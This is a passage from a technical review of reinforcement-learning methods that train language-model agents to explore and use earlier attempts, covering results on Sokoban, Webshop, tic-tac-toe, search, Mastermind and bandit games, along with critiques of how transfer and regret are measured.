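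The untrained model's attempts varied the most, followed by LaMer's, then those of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes whatever wins more probable, so the model tends to repeat a single strategy. With GiGPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, the second and third attempts raised the success rate on Sokoban by only 2.5 percentage points.

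Exploration requires the second attempt to differ from the first in a way that responds to what went wrong. Entropy measures how much attempts vary, but not whether they vary in this way. The untrained model's attempts varied most, but it solved very few tasks.

The best cross-episode discount depended on the task. Intermediate values such as 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and Webshop, while a larger value such as 0.9 worked best on MineSweeper. Jiang and colleagues suggest that MineSweeper benefits from giving early moves more credit for later success. This makes sense if early moves reveal where the mines are.

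The results for the other two tasks are more surprising, because the highest discounts did not score best. A LaMer trial ends at the first success, so a discount of 1 would make the objective equal to the chance of success within three attempts, which is what the researchers measured. A lower discount may help by making the credit less noisy. When the discount is close to 1, every pointless move in a failed first attempt gets nearly as much credit as the moves that finally solve the task.

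### What to carry forward

LaMer did better when the model saw only its reflections than when it also saw the full transcripts. The difference was 6 percentage points on MineSweeper, 4 on Webshop and less than 1 on Sokoban. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reflections alone give more concise and focused guidance.

A transcript might also do harm by giving the model mistakes to copy. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small language models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. The failed call stays in the context, where its wording can make the same call more likely even though the result shows it failed. A reflection that describes the mistake in other words could avoid some of this effect, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

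On Sokoban, LaMer with transcripts alone solved 34.8 per cent of puzzles, fewer than GiGPO did without any memory. Training over several attempts is therefore not enough by itself to improve results. ORBIT works without a reflection step, but its models use extended reasoning, which lets them review earlier episodes before they move. LaMer's separate reflection step may partly make up for having extended reasoning turned off. A direct test would train models with and without the reflection step on the same games, with extended reasoning on and off.

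A reflection can earn a high reward without being sound. In a MineSweeper example from Jiang and colleagues, the trained model recommends opening a square because it isn't next to any revealed square, then contradicts itself by saying the same square is next to a revealed 2. LaMer rewards the reflection for the success of the next episode, so training can reinforce contradictory advice if that episode happens to succeed.

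Two other projects focus on improving what passes between attempts. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to read a batch of attempts and write better standing instructions for the model that acts. *Meta-TTL* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and improves only the prompt that tells a model how to write such guidance. That guidance replaces the acting model's entire instructions for the next episode, and nothing else carries over, so any improvement between episodes must come from the guidance or from chance. In LaMer, by contrast, the same weights produce both the reflections and the moves.

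Restarting from the beginning can also discard good early moves. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the model identify the turn where an attempt went wrong and retry from there. Training then rewards the moves before the mistake separately from those after it. This saves turns but requires an environment that can be reset to the middle of an attempt. That is usually possible with a puzzle but not with a customer, who will remember a bad suggestion.

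### Learning how an opponent plays

In a competitive game, the most useful hidden fact may be the opponent's strategy. Yang and colleagues used MAGE to train Qwen3-4B on two competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. In Kuhn poker, two players each receive one card from a three-card deck and can only pass or bet. In each trial, the model plays three episodes against the same opponent without being told the opponent's type. It writes a reflection after each episode and carries only its reflections into the next one.

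The opponents come from a pool. In tic-tac-toe, they are a random player, players that favour certain patterns, and a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to try out continuations before it moves. In poker, they range from conservative to aggressive.

Rewards are hard to compare when a model plays different types of opponent. A draw against a strong search program may be an excellent result, but it scores lower than a win against a random player. Yang and colleagues therefore compare a trial only with others against the same type of opponent. When they mixed opponents within each comparison, the success rate in tic-tac-toe fell from 67.2 to 54.7 per cent.

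They also trained on Sokoban, Webshop and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a mug on a desk. The table shows the final success rates in per cent, including those from their own run of LaMer. The tic-tac-toe opponent is MCTS-100, a version of the search program.

| Task | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
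| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| Webshop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

The most convincing results are for tic-tac-toe and Webshop. The percentages are all consistent with 128 test games per task. If so, MAGE leads LaMer on ALFWorld by only two games. The methods differ little on poker because the original Qwen model already scored 64.8 per cent with a simple prompt, and Yang and colleagues consider 65.6 per cent the highest possible score against these opponents.

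GiGPO and MAGE trained on the same number of attempts per update, again 24. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the GiGPO model could read reflections on its earlier attempts during testing. If it couldn't, part of MAGE's advantage would come from the extra information, as in LaMer's main comparison.

The scores also depend on the number of attempts. Yang and colleagues trained with three attempts but ran some tests with up to ten. They count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so extra attempts can raise the score but never lower it. On Sokoban, MAGE's success rate rose from 40.6 per cent on the first attempt to 77.3 per cent at the end. Luck alone could produce a rise of that size, because three unrelated attempts at 40.6 per cent would solve 79 per cent of the puzzles if all were equally hard. Some puzzles are much harder than others, so MAGE's advantage over the other trained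 models is better evidence of learning than the rise.

LaMer also did worse in this comparison than in its own paper, where Jiang and colleagues found it well ahead of GiGPO on Sokoban and Webshop. Yang and colleagues found it behind GiGPO on both. The two groups used the same base model and discount, but Yang and colleagues turned on extended reasoning, and their GiGPO model was much stronger on Sokoban than the one in the LaMer paper. The benefit of training over several attempts may therefore depend on these settings.

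Yang and colleagues tested the reward by replacing MAGE's improvement score with the sum of rewards that LaMer uses. On ALFWorld, this made a difference of less than 2 percentage points. On Webshop, the version with summed rewards improved by only about 0.8 points over a trial. They conclude that rewarding improvement is more reliable. But if a task stays solved and the trial ends at the first success, the two objectives should favour the same plans, so the difference on Webshop may come from how stable the training was or from what happens after an early win. Repeated training runs would help distinguish these explanations.

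A model that trained against a single fixed opponent did slightly better against MCTS-100 than MAGE did after training against a pool. The pool was more useful against MCTS-1000, a stronger version of the program that is almost impossible to beat. MAGE drew 81.2 per cent of its first games against MCTS-1000 and all of its last ones, and it reached this level in fewer episodes than the model with one training opponent. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always produces at least a draw, so this result shows that MAGE learned a sound defence, which doesn't require working out the opponent's habits.

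MAGE also kept most of its advantage on altered versions of the single-player tasks. On Webshop tasks outside the training distribution, it succeeded 96.1 per cent of the time, compared with 68.8 per cent for GiGPO. After training on Sokoban with two boxes, it solved 91.4 per cent of puzzles with one box and 46.1 per cent of those with three.

### Searching again without knowing the result

In all these games, the environment shows whether an attempt has succeeded. Someone who asks a search agent a question usually can't provide that feedback, because they don't know the answer. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapts multi-attempt training to this situation.

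The MR-Search method trains a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In each episode, the model can search up to three times before it answers. It is then prompted to reflect on its answer, look for more evidence and answer again. The training program checks each answer against the correct one and rewards every episode that gets it right, without a discount, but never shows the model which of its answers were right.

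In one example, the model must find the founding year of an Australian government department that merged with another in 2013. It first answers 2015, the year a different department was created. When asked to reflect, it checks this answer against the date of the merger, searches again and changes its answer to 2002, which is correct.

MR-Search gives each episode its own credit. It compares the first answer with the first answers in other trials on the same question, the second with the other second answers, and so on. It then adds the later results to the earlier ones. Suppose there are five trials, and in one of them the three answers are wrong, right and right. In the other four trials, one first answer, two second answers and two third answers are right. The three answers then score

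$$0-0.25=-0.25,\qquad 1-0.5=0.5,\qquad 1-0.5=0.5 .$$

The first episode gets the sum of all three, which is +0.75. Training therefore reinforces the searches that led to a wrong first answer, because better answers followed.

Xiao and colleagues trained two base models, the 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and tested them on seven sets of questions. The score is the percentage of final answers that match the correct one, so an early correct answer doesn't count if the model later abandons it. The larger model averaged 46.0 per cent with MR-Search and 42.1 per cent with Search-R1, an ordinary reinforcement learning method for search. The smaller model averaged 41.4 per cent with MR-Search and 34.7 per cent with Search-R1. Its gains were largest on questions that combine facts from several documents. On HotpotQA, one such set, it scored 41.9 per cent with MR-Search and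 32.6 per cent with Search-R1. On NQ, a set of simpler questions that people had typed into Google, it scored 47.7 and 46.2 per cent.

In these results, Search-R1 answers once, while MR-Search can search and answer several times, consulting its earlier attempts. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave Search-R1 the same reflection prompts during testing. Its accuracy improved only slightly with further attempts, and MR-Search remained ahead. MR-Search also did better than taking the most common answer from several independent Search-R1 attempts. The methods trained on the same questions, but MR-Search makes several attempts each time it practises a question, and the paper doesn't report matching the total number of attempts.

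Another experiment separates learning to use earlier attempts from learning to prepare for later ones. Xiao and colleagues set the cross-episode discount to zero, so the model still received its earlier attempts as input, but each episode was credited only for its own answer. In the five-trial example, the first episode's credit would fall from +0.75 to −0.25. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 46.0 to 43.8 per cent, close to the 43.5 per cent the paper reports for Search-R1 in this comparison.

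This suggests that most of the benefit came from crediting early searches for later answers. The evidence is limited because the effect of the discount is only 2.2 points, and the paper's figure for Search-R1 differs by 1.4 points between this comparison and the main one. The experiment is still more informative than giving an ordinary model its old transcripts, since both versions had practised with earlier attempts in their context.

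Xiao and colleagues also tried giving no reward for the first two episodes of a trial and rewarding only the last two. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 43.2 per cent on ASearcher, a set of questions that need longer searches, but fell by 0.3 to 4.2 points on each of the seven other sets. Many questions in those seven sets need only one or two searches. For such questions, rewarding a correct first answer seems to teach the model more than giving it freedom to explore.

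## Do the learned strategies carry over to new games and to practical work?

In most tests so far, models faced new hidden answers in games they had already practised. They couldn't succeed by memorising the answers, but they may have learned how to play those particular games rather than how to gather information in general. To tell the difference, researchers can change the rules of a familiar game, leave a game out of training, or give the model practical work such as finding a fault in a program. The PAPRIKA, LaMer and ORBIT projects tested altered games and new games, but the closest they came to practical work was simulation.

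### Familiar games with changes

In PAPRIKA, GPT-4o-mini wrote the hidden answers for both training and testing in twenty questions and guess my city, so a model could benefit from learning which kinds of answer GPT-4o-mini tends to choose. When Tajwar and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 159 topics and 91 cities from LMRL Gym, none of which appear in their own lists, it kept most of its improvement.

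Tajwar and colleagues also tested the model on Wordle with different word lengths. The model had practised with five-letter words and six guesses, and now had ten guesses to find words of four letters or of six to ten letters. It won more of these games than the original Llama. The researchers call this a new task group, but the feedback and reasoning are the same as in ordinary Wordle, one of the training games. The result shows that the model learned more than a list of five-letter words, but not that it can handle a different game.

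Other changes to the games removed the advantage. PAPRIKA's training included a bandit game in which only the final choice counts, but in the version Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, every button press counts towards the score. The PAPRIKA model lost less reward than the original Llama when there were few buttons, but the gap closed as the number of buttons grew. When Pedrozo and colleagues limited guess my city to yes-or-no questions about 40 large cities, the PAPRIKA model won slightly fewer games than the original.

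Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with LaMer and with ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes and MineSweeper boards with three mines, then tested both models on boards with more boxes and mines. Success fell for both, but LaMer stayed ahead at every level. On the hardest boards, it led by about 10 percentage points on Sokoban, down from 12 in the main tests, and by about 5 on MineSweeper, down from 19. Some narrowing is expected when boards are so hard that neither model wins often.

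### Household tasks of a new type

ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks, allowed a larger change. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four of its six task types and held out the other two, one that involves cooling an object and one that involves moving two objects. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Type of task | Used in training | Prompting only | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
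|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | Yes | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Examine an object under a light | Yes | 52.9 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Clean an object and put it away | Yes | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| Heat an object and put it away | Yes | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Cool an object and put it away | No | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Move two objects | No | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

Heating and cooling tasks have nearly the same steps, and the untrained model did about equally well on both. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised success by 42 points on heating tasks but by only 15 on cooling tasks. LaMer raised it by 45 points on heating and 38 on cooling. Most of what the model learned from heating and the other training tasks therefore seems to have carried over to cooling with LaMer, but not with ordinary reinforcement learning.

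LaMer's 23-point lead on cooling tasks may partly reflect a general advantage, because it also led by 22 points on cleaning tasks, which both models had practised. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many attempts these figures count. If the figures count success within three attempts, part of LaMer's lead may come from its access to earlier attempts, as in the main comparison.

The new tasks are also fairly similar to the training tasks. All six types use the same kinds of rooms and objects, and the prompt lists the actions available on each turn, so the model doesn't have to discover that it can cool something. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that LaMer can generalise to harder environments of the same kind or to fairly similar ones, and they treat adaptation to completely new environments as a possibility for future work. They didn't test whether practice on Sokoban, for example, helps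 a model with online shopping.

### Leaving one game out of ten

Tajwar and colleagues tested transfer between games by training Llama on nine of PAPRIKA's ten task groups and testing it on the tenth, then repeating this with other groups left out. The trained model did better than the original on every left-out group they report, but by widely varying amounts.

The clearest gain was in the bandit game, where success rose from 42.25 to 62.25 per cent even though the model had not trained on bandit games. The model gets 20 presses to divide among five buttons, then names the best one. The best button pays out on 60 to 70 per cent of presses, and each of the others on no more than 30 to 40 per cent. The model played four games with each of 100 random sets of payoffs, so a rise of 20 points is very unlikely to be chance.

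Even so, 62.25 per cent is not a high score for this game. A player who presses each button four times, whatever the results, and then names the one with the most rewards would be right about 76 per cent of the time. Training on other games improved the model's poor play, but the model still didn't explore efficiently.

Part of the gain may also come from better formatting. A bandit game requires 21 messages, and a single message in the wrong format loses the game. A model that formats 98 per cent of its messages correctly would complete only 65 per cent of its games without a formatting error, rising to 81 per cent if it formats 99 per cent correctly. Five of the nine groups that remained in training require the same answer format, so the model had many chances to learn it. In Playpen, too, most of the improvement on games not used in training came from finishing more games within the rules.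 To settle the question, researchers would need to report how often each model lost a bandit game through formatting and how often it named the wrong button.

The model improved only minimally at Mastermind when Tajwar and colleagues left that game out of training, even though the training data still included Wordle, a similar game. Wordle marks each letter separately, whereas Mastermind gives only totals, so the player has to combine several replies to work out which digits are right. Practice at choosing guesses may help little if the model can't make these deductions reliably.

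Tajwar and colleagues accept that training may not transfer to some games and could even make a model worse at others. They expect transfer to improve as the number of training games grows, but each of their tests used nine training groups, so the results can't confirm this. A direct check would be to train separate models on two, four and eight groups, then test them all on the same left-out games.

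### From five games to two others

Lin and colleagues designed ORBIT around tests on new games. They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack. In their version of blackjack, the model chooses which face-down card to draw, so it can use what earlier episodes revealed about the deck. They then tested the models on Maze and Mastermind, with 256 different tasks per game and three episodes per task.

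In Maze, the model has nine moves to reach a goal and can see only the four squares next to it. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per episode to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. There are 120 such codes, and a wrong guess can get eight different replies. A perfect player starts with one guess, and the replies can lead to at most 8 different second guesses and 64 different third guesses, which together cover at most 73 of the 120 codes. No player can therefore win the first episode reliably, but a perfect player could work out the code from the six guesses in the first two episodes and always win the third.

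The table shows how often Qwen3-8B succeeded in the third episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning used the same five games but rewarded success in a single episode.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT more than doubled the success rate in both games, which is the strongest evidence of transfer from any of the three projects. The improvement depended more on training over several episodes in Mastermind than in Maze. In Maze, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 23 points, compared with ORBIT's 33. In Mastermind, the success rate with ordinary reinforcement learning fell from 27 to 21 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance.

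ORBIT's success rate also rose from one episode to the next in both games, while the rate for ordinary reinforcement learning levelled off or fell. This suggests that the ORBIT model was using its earlier attempts rather than just playing better from the start. It still failed to find the code in about two fifths of third episodes, by which point a perfect player would always know it.

In Maze, Lin and colleagues counted how many new squares each model visited after a failure. In the second episode, the untrained model visited 1.64 new squares on average, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single episodes visited 4.11, and the ORBIT model visited 4.69. In the third episode, after two failures, the averages were 0.94, 1.27 and 1.48. Ordinary training was therefore enough to produce most of the extra exploration. The comparison is imperfect because each model failed on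 a different set of mazes. A model that solves the easy mazes at once is left with harder ones, which may have more or fewer squares within reach.

### Larger models and GPT-5.2

Lin and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models did better on the two test games, especially in the third episode. Size made little difference in the first episode, where the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse than a smaller one. The researchers suggest that larger models may use more of the first episode to gather information.

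The way the researchers chose which version of each model to report could contribute to this pattern. To compare model sizes, they saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest success rate in the third episode of the test games. This favours versions that do well at the end of a trial, regardless of how they do at the beginning. It also makes the scores somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test games both to choose the version and to evaluate it. The Qwen3-8B results in the table don't have this problem, because they come from the version at the end of training.

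According to Lin and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model matched GPT-5.2 on average across both games. GPT-5.2 ran at high reasoning effort but had no special training for the task, while the Qwen model had practised three episodes in a row with the same general instructions. The result shows that a small model with suitable practice can match a much larger one on two short games. It isn't evidence about the strongest models of 2026, because OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5.2, including GPT-6 Astra.

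Lin and colleagues contrast their results with PAPRIKA's, which they describe as relatively weak on several games, citing a 2 per cent success rate on Mastermind. But the two projects used very different versions of the game. PAPRIKA's codes have four digits from 0 to 9, with repeats allowed, so there are 10,000 possible codes, and the model has a single episode of 12 guesses. Twelve different blind guesses would find the code about 0.1 per cent of the time. In ORBIT's version, three blind guesses would win 2.5 per cent of first episodes, more than the 2 per cent cited for PAPRIKA.

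The starting models differ as well. With extended reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B won 27 per cent of third episodes in ORBIT's version of Mastermind before any training. Llama-3.1-8B has no such mode and was asked to keep its reasoning short. These figures aren't enough to tell which training method transfers better. To find out, researchers would have to train the same starting model with each method and test the results on the same version of the game.

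### What counts as an unseen game?

Researchers call a game unseen if the model didn't play it during fine-tuning, but the model may still have read about it. Mastermind and Battleship are famous games, and the text used to pretrain language models probably includes their rules and strategy advice. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning is still valid, because both versions start with the same knowledge. But an improvement might mean that fine-tuning taught the model to apply advice it had already read, which would be of little help in a game that nobody has written about.

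A new game can also resemble one from training. ORBIT trained on Wordle and tested on Mastermind, so its model had already practised narrowing down a hidden sequence from partial matches. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation for ORBIT's result, because ordinary reinforcement learning on the same games, including Wordle, didn't help with Mastermind. Wordle also didn't help PAPRIKA's model much with the harder version of Mastermind that PAPRIKA used. ORBIT's success on Mastermind may still have depended on combining practice on Wordle with practice over several episodes. Training another ORBIT model without Wordle would test this. Maze is less like the training games, none of which involves finding a route. ORBIT's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning was 10 points on Maze, compared with 38 on Mastermind.

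PAPRIKA's tests have the same problem. Without guess my city, the training data still includes thousands of episodes of twenty questions, and in both games the player asks questions about something hidden and then names it. A stricter test would leave out every game of a given kind. For example, researchers could remove all games in which the player guesses a sequence and learns how close the guess was, and then test the model on one of them.

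Lin and colleagues avoided testing on variants of the training games, such as larger Minesweeper boards or longer Wordle words. They argue that success on such variants quickly reaches a ceiling and that adaptation is hard to tell from memorisation. Leaving out whole games deals with this problem, but the model may still know those games from its original training. To address that, researchers need games with invented rules, like the ones in ARC-AGI-3. They would also need to choose the final version of the model using a separate set of games, so that the test games don't influence the choice.

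Winning isn't a perfect measure of gathering information, either, because a model can win by guessing a likely answer. The benchmark by Huang and colleagues scores the information a model obtains separately from its answer. It also turns each problem into several test cases with the same starting information but different hidden answers, so a model that always guesses the most likely answer fails the cases with other answers.

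Some of the problems Huang and colleagues used are very different from parlour games. In one set, the model has a list of rules for how genes switch each other on and off, but doesn't know the starting state of some of the genes and has to ask about the ones that determine the outcome. Huang and colleagues tested general-purpose models rather than models trained on guessing games. If PAPRIKA's model obtained enough information on these problems more often than the original Llama, that would be better evidence of a general skill than another win at a well-known game.

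### Simulated debugging and customer service

Two of PAPRIKA's task groups are meant to represent practical work. Tajwar and colleagues designed the cellular automata game as a simple model of programming, in which a programmer writes code, runs it, sees that the output is wrong and tries again.

The game leaves out much of the information gathering involved in debugging. A programmer can choose what to test, for example by running the program on a small input or printing a value halfway through, but the game's inputs are fixed. A rule in the game has eight entries, one for each pattern of three neighbouring cells, and the two ends of a row count as neighbours. If the model could choose its own input, it could pick the row 00010111, which contains all eight patterns, and learn the entire rule from the output. A row of zeros would reveal only one entry. Letting the model choose inputs would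 therefore reward well-planned tests, which the existing game can't do.

The model can also win without finding the right rule. If the examples contain only six of the eight patterns, four different rules fit them, and any of the four counts as a success. The equivalent in programming is code that passes the available tests but may fail on other inputs, which an experienced programmer would check by looking for another test.

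Customer service is closer to real troubleshooting because the model can choose what to ask. In one case, a refrigerator is beeping because its door is slightly open. GPT-4o-mini plays the customer, and its instructions include this cause.

The simulated customer is easier to help than a real one in some ways, because it knows the true cause when it describes the outcome of each check, while a real customer may misread a display or try the wrong switch. But it can also be harder to help, because only the problem and its solution are fixed. If the agent asks how old the refrigerator is or whether the light works, GPT-4o-mini has to make up an answer, which may mislead the agent.

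The scoring also differs from what a company would want. It counts turns, so a message that lists ten common remedies counts the same as one that suggests a single check, although a real customer might spend an hour trying all ten. The agent is instructed to keep its replies short, but long replies don't lower its score. It is also told not to send the customer elsewhere if the product is made by the company it represents. In real customer service, passing a dangerous electrical fault to a technician may be the right decision.

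PAPRIKA's model solved more of these simulated problems than the original Llama, but it had trained on problems of the same kind, and GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets. The improvement shows that practice on simulated customers helps with other simulated customers, but not that practice on games helps with customer service or that either kind of practice helps with real people.

### Has training on games helped with real debugging?

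None of the three projects tested its trained models on faults in real software, so their results don't show that practice on games makes a model better at debugging. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because training on twenty questions barely improved Hartmann and colleagues' two models on another practical task, simulated medical interviews.

Transfer to debugging could plausibly be weak. In twenty questions, the model knows what kind of thing it is looking for, gets one-word replies, and can ask any question at any time. A programmer may have to read thousands of lines of code before thinking of a useful test, and a failed repair can introduce a new fault. A model that has learned to divide a set of animals into equal halves still needs to know which parts of a program could cause an error, and better questioning can't make up for a lack of that knowledge.

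On the other hand, some useful habits don't depend on the subject. A model that has learned to try something different after a failure, as ORBIT's did in new mazes, might avoid repeating a failed fix when it works on code. Experiments would need to test whether it does so in a large program.

Such an experiment is feasible because Tajwar and colleagues have released their trained model's weights, and the original Llama is also available. Researchers could give both models the same broken programs and the same tools for running tests and inspecting values, then count how many faults each model repairs and how many of its checks narrow down the cause. A third copy of Llama, given the same amount of training on debugging instead of games, would also be a useful comparison. Even if games helped, a developer who only wants a better debugger might gain more from training the model on broken programs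 directly.

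## Does the training teach a model to spend early turns for a later payoff?

A model that wins more games after training may have learned to give up an early turn for a later payoff, but it could also have improved in other ways. Suppose a Wordle player knows the hidden word is "boast", "coast", "roast" or "toast". Naming one of them could win immediately. Guessing "carob" can't win, but the reply shows whether the word contains a b, a c or an r, which is enough to identify it. The better choice depends on how many guesses remain.

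| Guesses left | Chance of winning by naming words | Chance of winning after testing "carob" first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

A model that had learned to spend early turns for a later payoff within an episode would take more informative early actions and make fewer early guesses with little chance of success. It would also switch to using what it knew as the turns ran out, and probe less when the information had no later use. These last two changes are especially important because they distinguish a model that weighs the value of information from one that asks questions out of habit.

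A higher success rate doesn't show any of these changes, because a model can also win more often by drawing better conclusions from the same evidence. Tajwar and colleagues give an example from Wordle in which the hidden word is "toast". The original 8-billion-parameter Llama and the version trained with PAPRIKA both open with "house". The original later considers "toast" in its reasoning, wrongly rejects it and guesses "costs". The trained model guesses "boost", "coast", "boast" and finally "toast". Since both models open with the same word, the trained model wins by using the replies better, though it wastes a turn on "boast" after learning that the word has no b.

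### Measuring exploration with regret

In a bandit game, conclusions are easier to draw, since the player mainly has to keep track of how often each button has paid out. Researchers also know which strategies work well and can compare a model with them. The usual measure is regret, the reward a player loses on average by not always pressing the best button. Over $T$ presses it is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}),$$

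where $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best button and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the button pressed on turn $t$. If the best of five buttons pays 1 point on 60 per cent of presses and the others on 40 per cent, each press of a wrong button costs 0.2 points on average. A player who presses the best button 70 times out of 100 has a regret of 30 × 0.2, or 6 points.

Low regret in a short game doesn't necessarily mean good exploration. Suppose a careful player presses each of the five buttons ten times and then always identifies the best one. The 40 wrong presses add 8 points of regret, and regret then stops rising. A hasty player settles on a button almost immediately and is right half the time, so the average regret grows by 0.1 points per press. The hasty player's regret is 5 points after 50 presses, lower than the careful player's 8, but it reaches 10 after 100 presses and 100 after 1,000.

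Lower regret after training could therefore mean that a model explores better or that it commits to a button sooner. To distinguish the two, researchers also need to examine which buttons the model presses and when.

### Imitating an algorithm that explores

In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) trained Google's proprietary Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate UCB, the algorithm that PAPRIKA's curriculum uses to choose tasks. Here UCB presses the button whose average payoff plus exploration bonus is highest. The bonus is $\alpha\sqrt{\ln t/n}$, where $t$ is the number of presses so far, $n$ is the number on that button and $\alpha$ sets how much the algorithm explores. Supervised fine-tuning taught Flash to predict UCB's next press from the list of earlier presses and rewards.

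The training games that gave the best results had 20 options with similar payoffs and lasted 1,000 presses. Nie and colleagues then tested the model on 16 versions of the bandit game. These had 5 or 20 options, presented as videos or items of clothing, and varied in reward type and difficulty. Each player played every version 30 times.

The table shows win rates from comparisons between players. A player wins a comparison if it earns significantly more reward than the other player on the same version of the game. If the difference isn't significant, neither player wins.

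| Player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full history | 27.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, full history | 45.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, summary of each option's results | 60.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash after imitating UCB, full history | 65.6% |
| UCB | 90.6% |

After imitation training, Flash outperformed the larger Pro model but remained well behind UCB. Training only on easy games with five options also helped Flash on hard games with 20, where its win rate was 48.4 per cent. The untrained model's was 34.0 per cent, even with a summary of earlier results.

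Nie and colleagues tracked how often players chose the best option, to see whether they moved from exploration to exploitation. UCB had chosen it on 32.7 per cent of presses by press 100 and 65.0 per cent by press 1,000. For untrained Flash with a summary, the share rose only from 9.3 to 10.7 per cent.

They also tracked how often the least-pressed option was chosen, apparently as a percentage of an equal share. The figures can't be shares of all presses, because UCB's is 82.3 per cent after 100 presses and the least-pressed of five options can't receive more than 20 per cent. By press 1,000, UCB's figure had fallen to 15.3 per cent. Untrained Flash's fell from 10.2 to 1.1 per cent, so on this reading it neglected some options from the start.

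Nie and colleagues fitted the growth of regret with a curve that combines a steadily rising part with one that flattens over time. Regret rises steadily if a player keeps making the same mistakes, and flattens if the player increasingly chooses the best option. The fine-tuned Flash model's regret flattened, which suggests that it learned to explore first and exploit later.

However, UCB doesn't consider how many turns remain. Suppose button A has an average payoff of 0.6 after 15 presses and button B has an average of 0.4 after 5. With $\alpha=1$, A scores 1.05 and B scores 1.17, so UCB presses B. It would do so whether 1,000 presses remained or only one, even though A is the better choice on the last press because learning more about B is no longer useful. A model that imitated UCB perfectly would explore less as it collected evidence, but not because the game was about to end.

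Nie and colleagues also tested film recommendation, where the best choice depends on the user. Fine-tuned Flash had a win rate of 28.6 per cent when it saw only the history. The rate rose to 89.3 per cent when the prompts in training and testing also gave each film's estimated payoff and exploration bonus. The model then only had to add the two numbers and pick the film with the largest total to follow the algorithm. The software had already calculated how much exploration was worth, so the high score doesn't show that the model learned to estimate this itself.

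### Learning from the rewards themselves

Reinforcement learning can teach a model the value of exploration without giving it an algorithm to copy. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model, on games with 50 presses. The model wrote out its reasoning before each press. Training gave each press credit for the rewards that followed it, so an early press that gave up immediate reward could get credit for good choices it made possible later.

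Before training, the models stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses. In games with ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40 per cent of the buttons on average, while the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25 per cent.

Training lowered regret for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. Schmied and colleagues also report that the share of buttons the smaller model tried fell at 10,000 updates, but had risen by 12 percentage points after 30,000. Even then, the model tried only about half of the buttons. If its choices of which buttons to try were unrelated to their payoffs, it would never press the best one in about half of its games.

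The number of buttons tried doesn't show whether the model explored at the right time. A button first pressed on turn 50 counts the same as one first pressed on turn 5, although only the earlier result can guide later presses. Regret is also hard to interpret in games this short. With 20 buttons, the larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 presses. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the length of the game, since UCB uses many of its presses to try buttons.

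In another test, they gave the 2-billion-parameter model prepared histories, so that differences in the evidence it had collected couldn't affect its choice. When the history contained up to ten repetitions of one button, the model chose the most frequent button 70 per cent of the time before training and 35 per cent after. Choices of buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far rose from 8 to 35 per cent. Training therefore changed how the model responded to the same evidence, but these other choices may have been either useful exploration or just more random.

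Schmied and colleagues increased exploration further by adding 1 point of reward during training whenever the model pressed an untried button. The share of buttons tried rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and regret fell. But the bonus also changed what the model learned. A new button earned the extra point even on the last press, when the result couldn't help, so training rewarded trying new buttons for its own sake, not only when it was likely to pay off later.

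In another test, a program pressed every button once before the model took over. This improved performance more than any other exploration method tested, and the 27-billion-parameter model almost matched UCB. This suggests that the model's main weakness was collecting evidence, and that it could use the evidence well once it had enough.

Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning in this set-up. When Schmied and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 32,000 games played by UCB, its regret was close to UCB's. Reinforcement learning had an advantage in principle because, unlike copying UCB, it could teach the model to explore less near the end of a game. Comparing the two trained models' last few presses would show whether it taught this.

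### Choosing games with low regret

A third approach uses regret to choose training examples. According to Lin and colleagues, Park and colleagues' method, Iterative RMFT, repeatedly selects a model's own games by their regret and trains the model to imitate them. It was evaluated mainly on standard bandit games.

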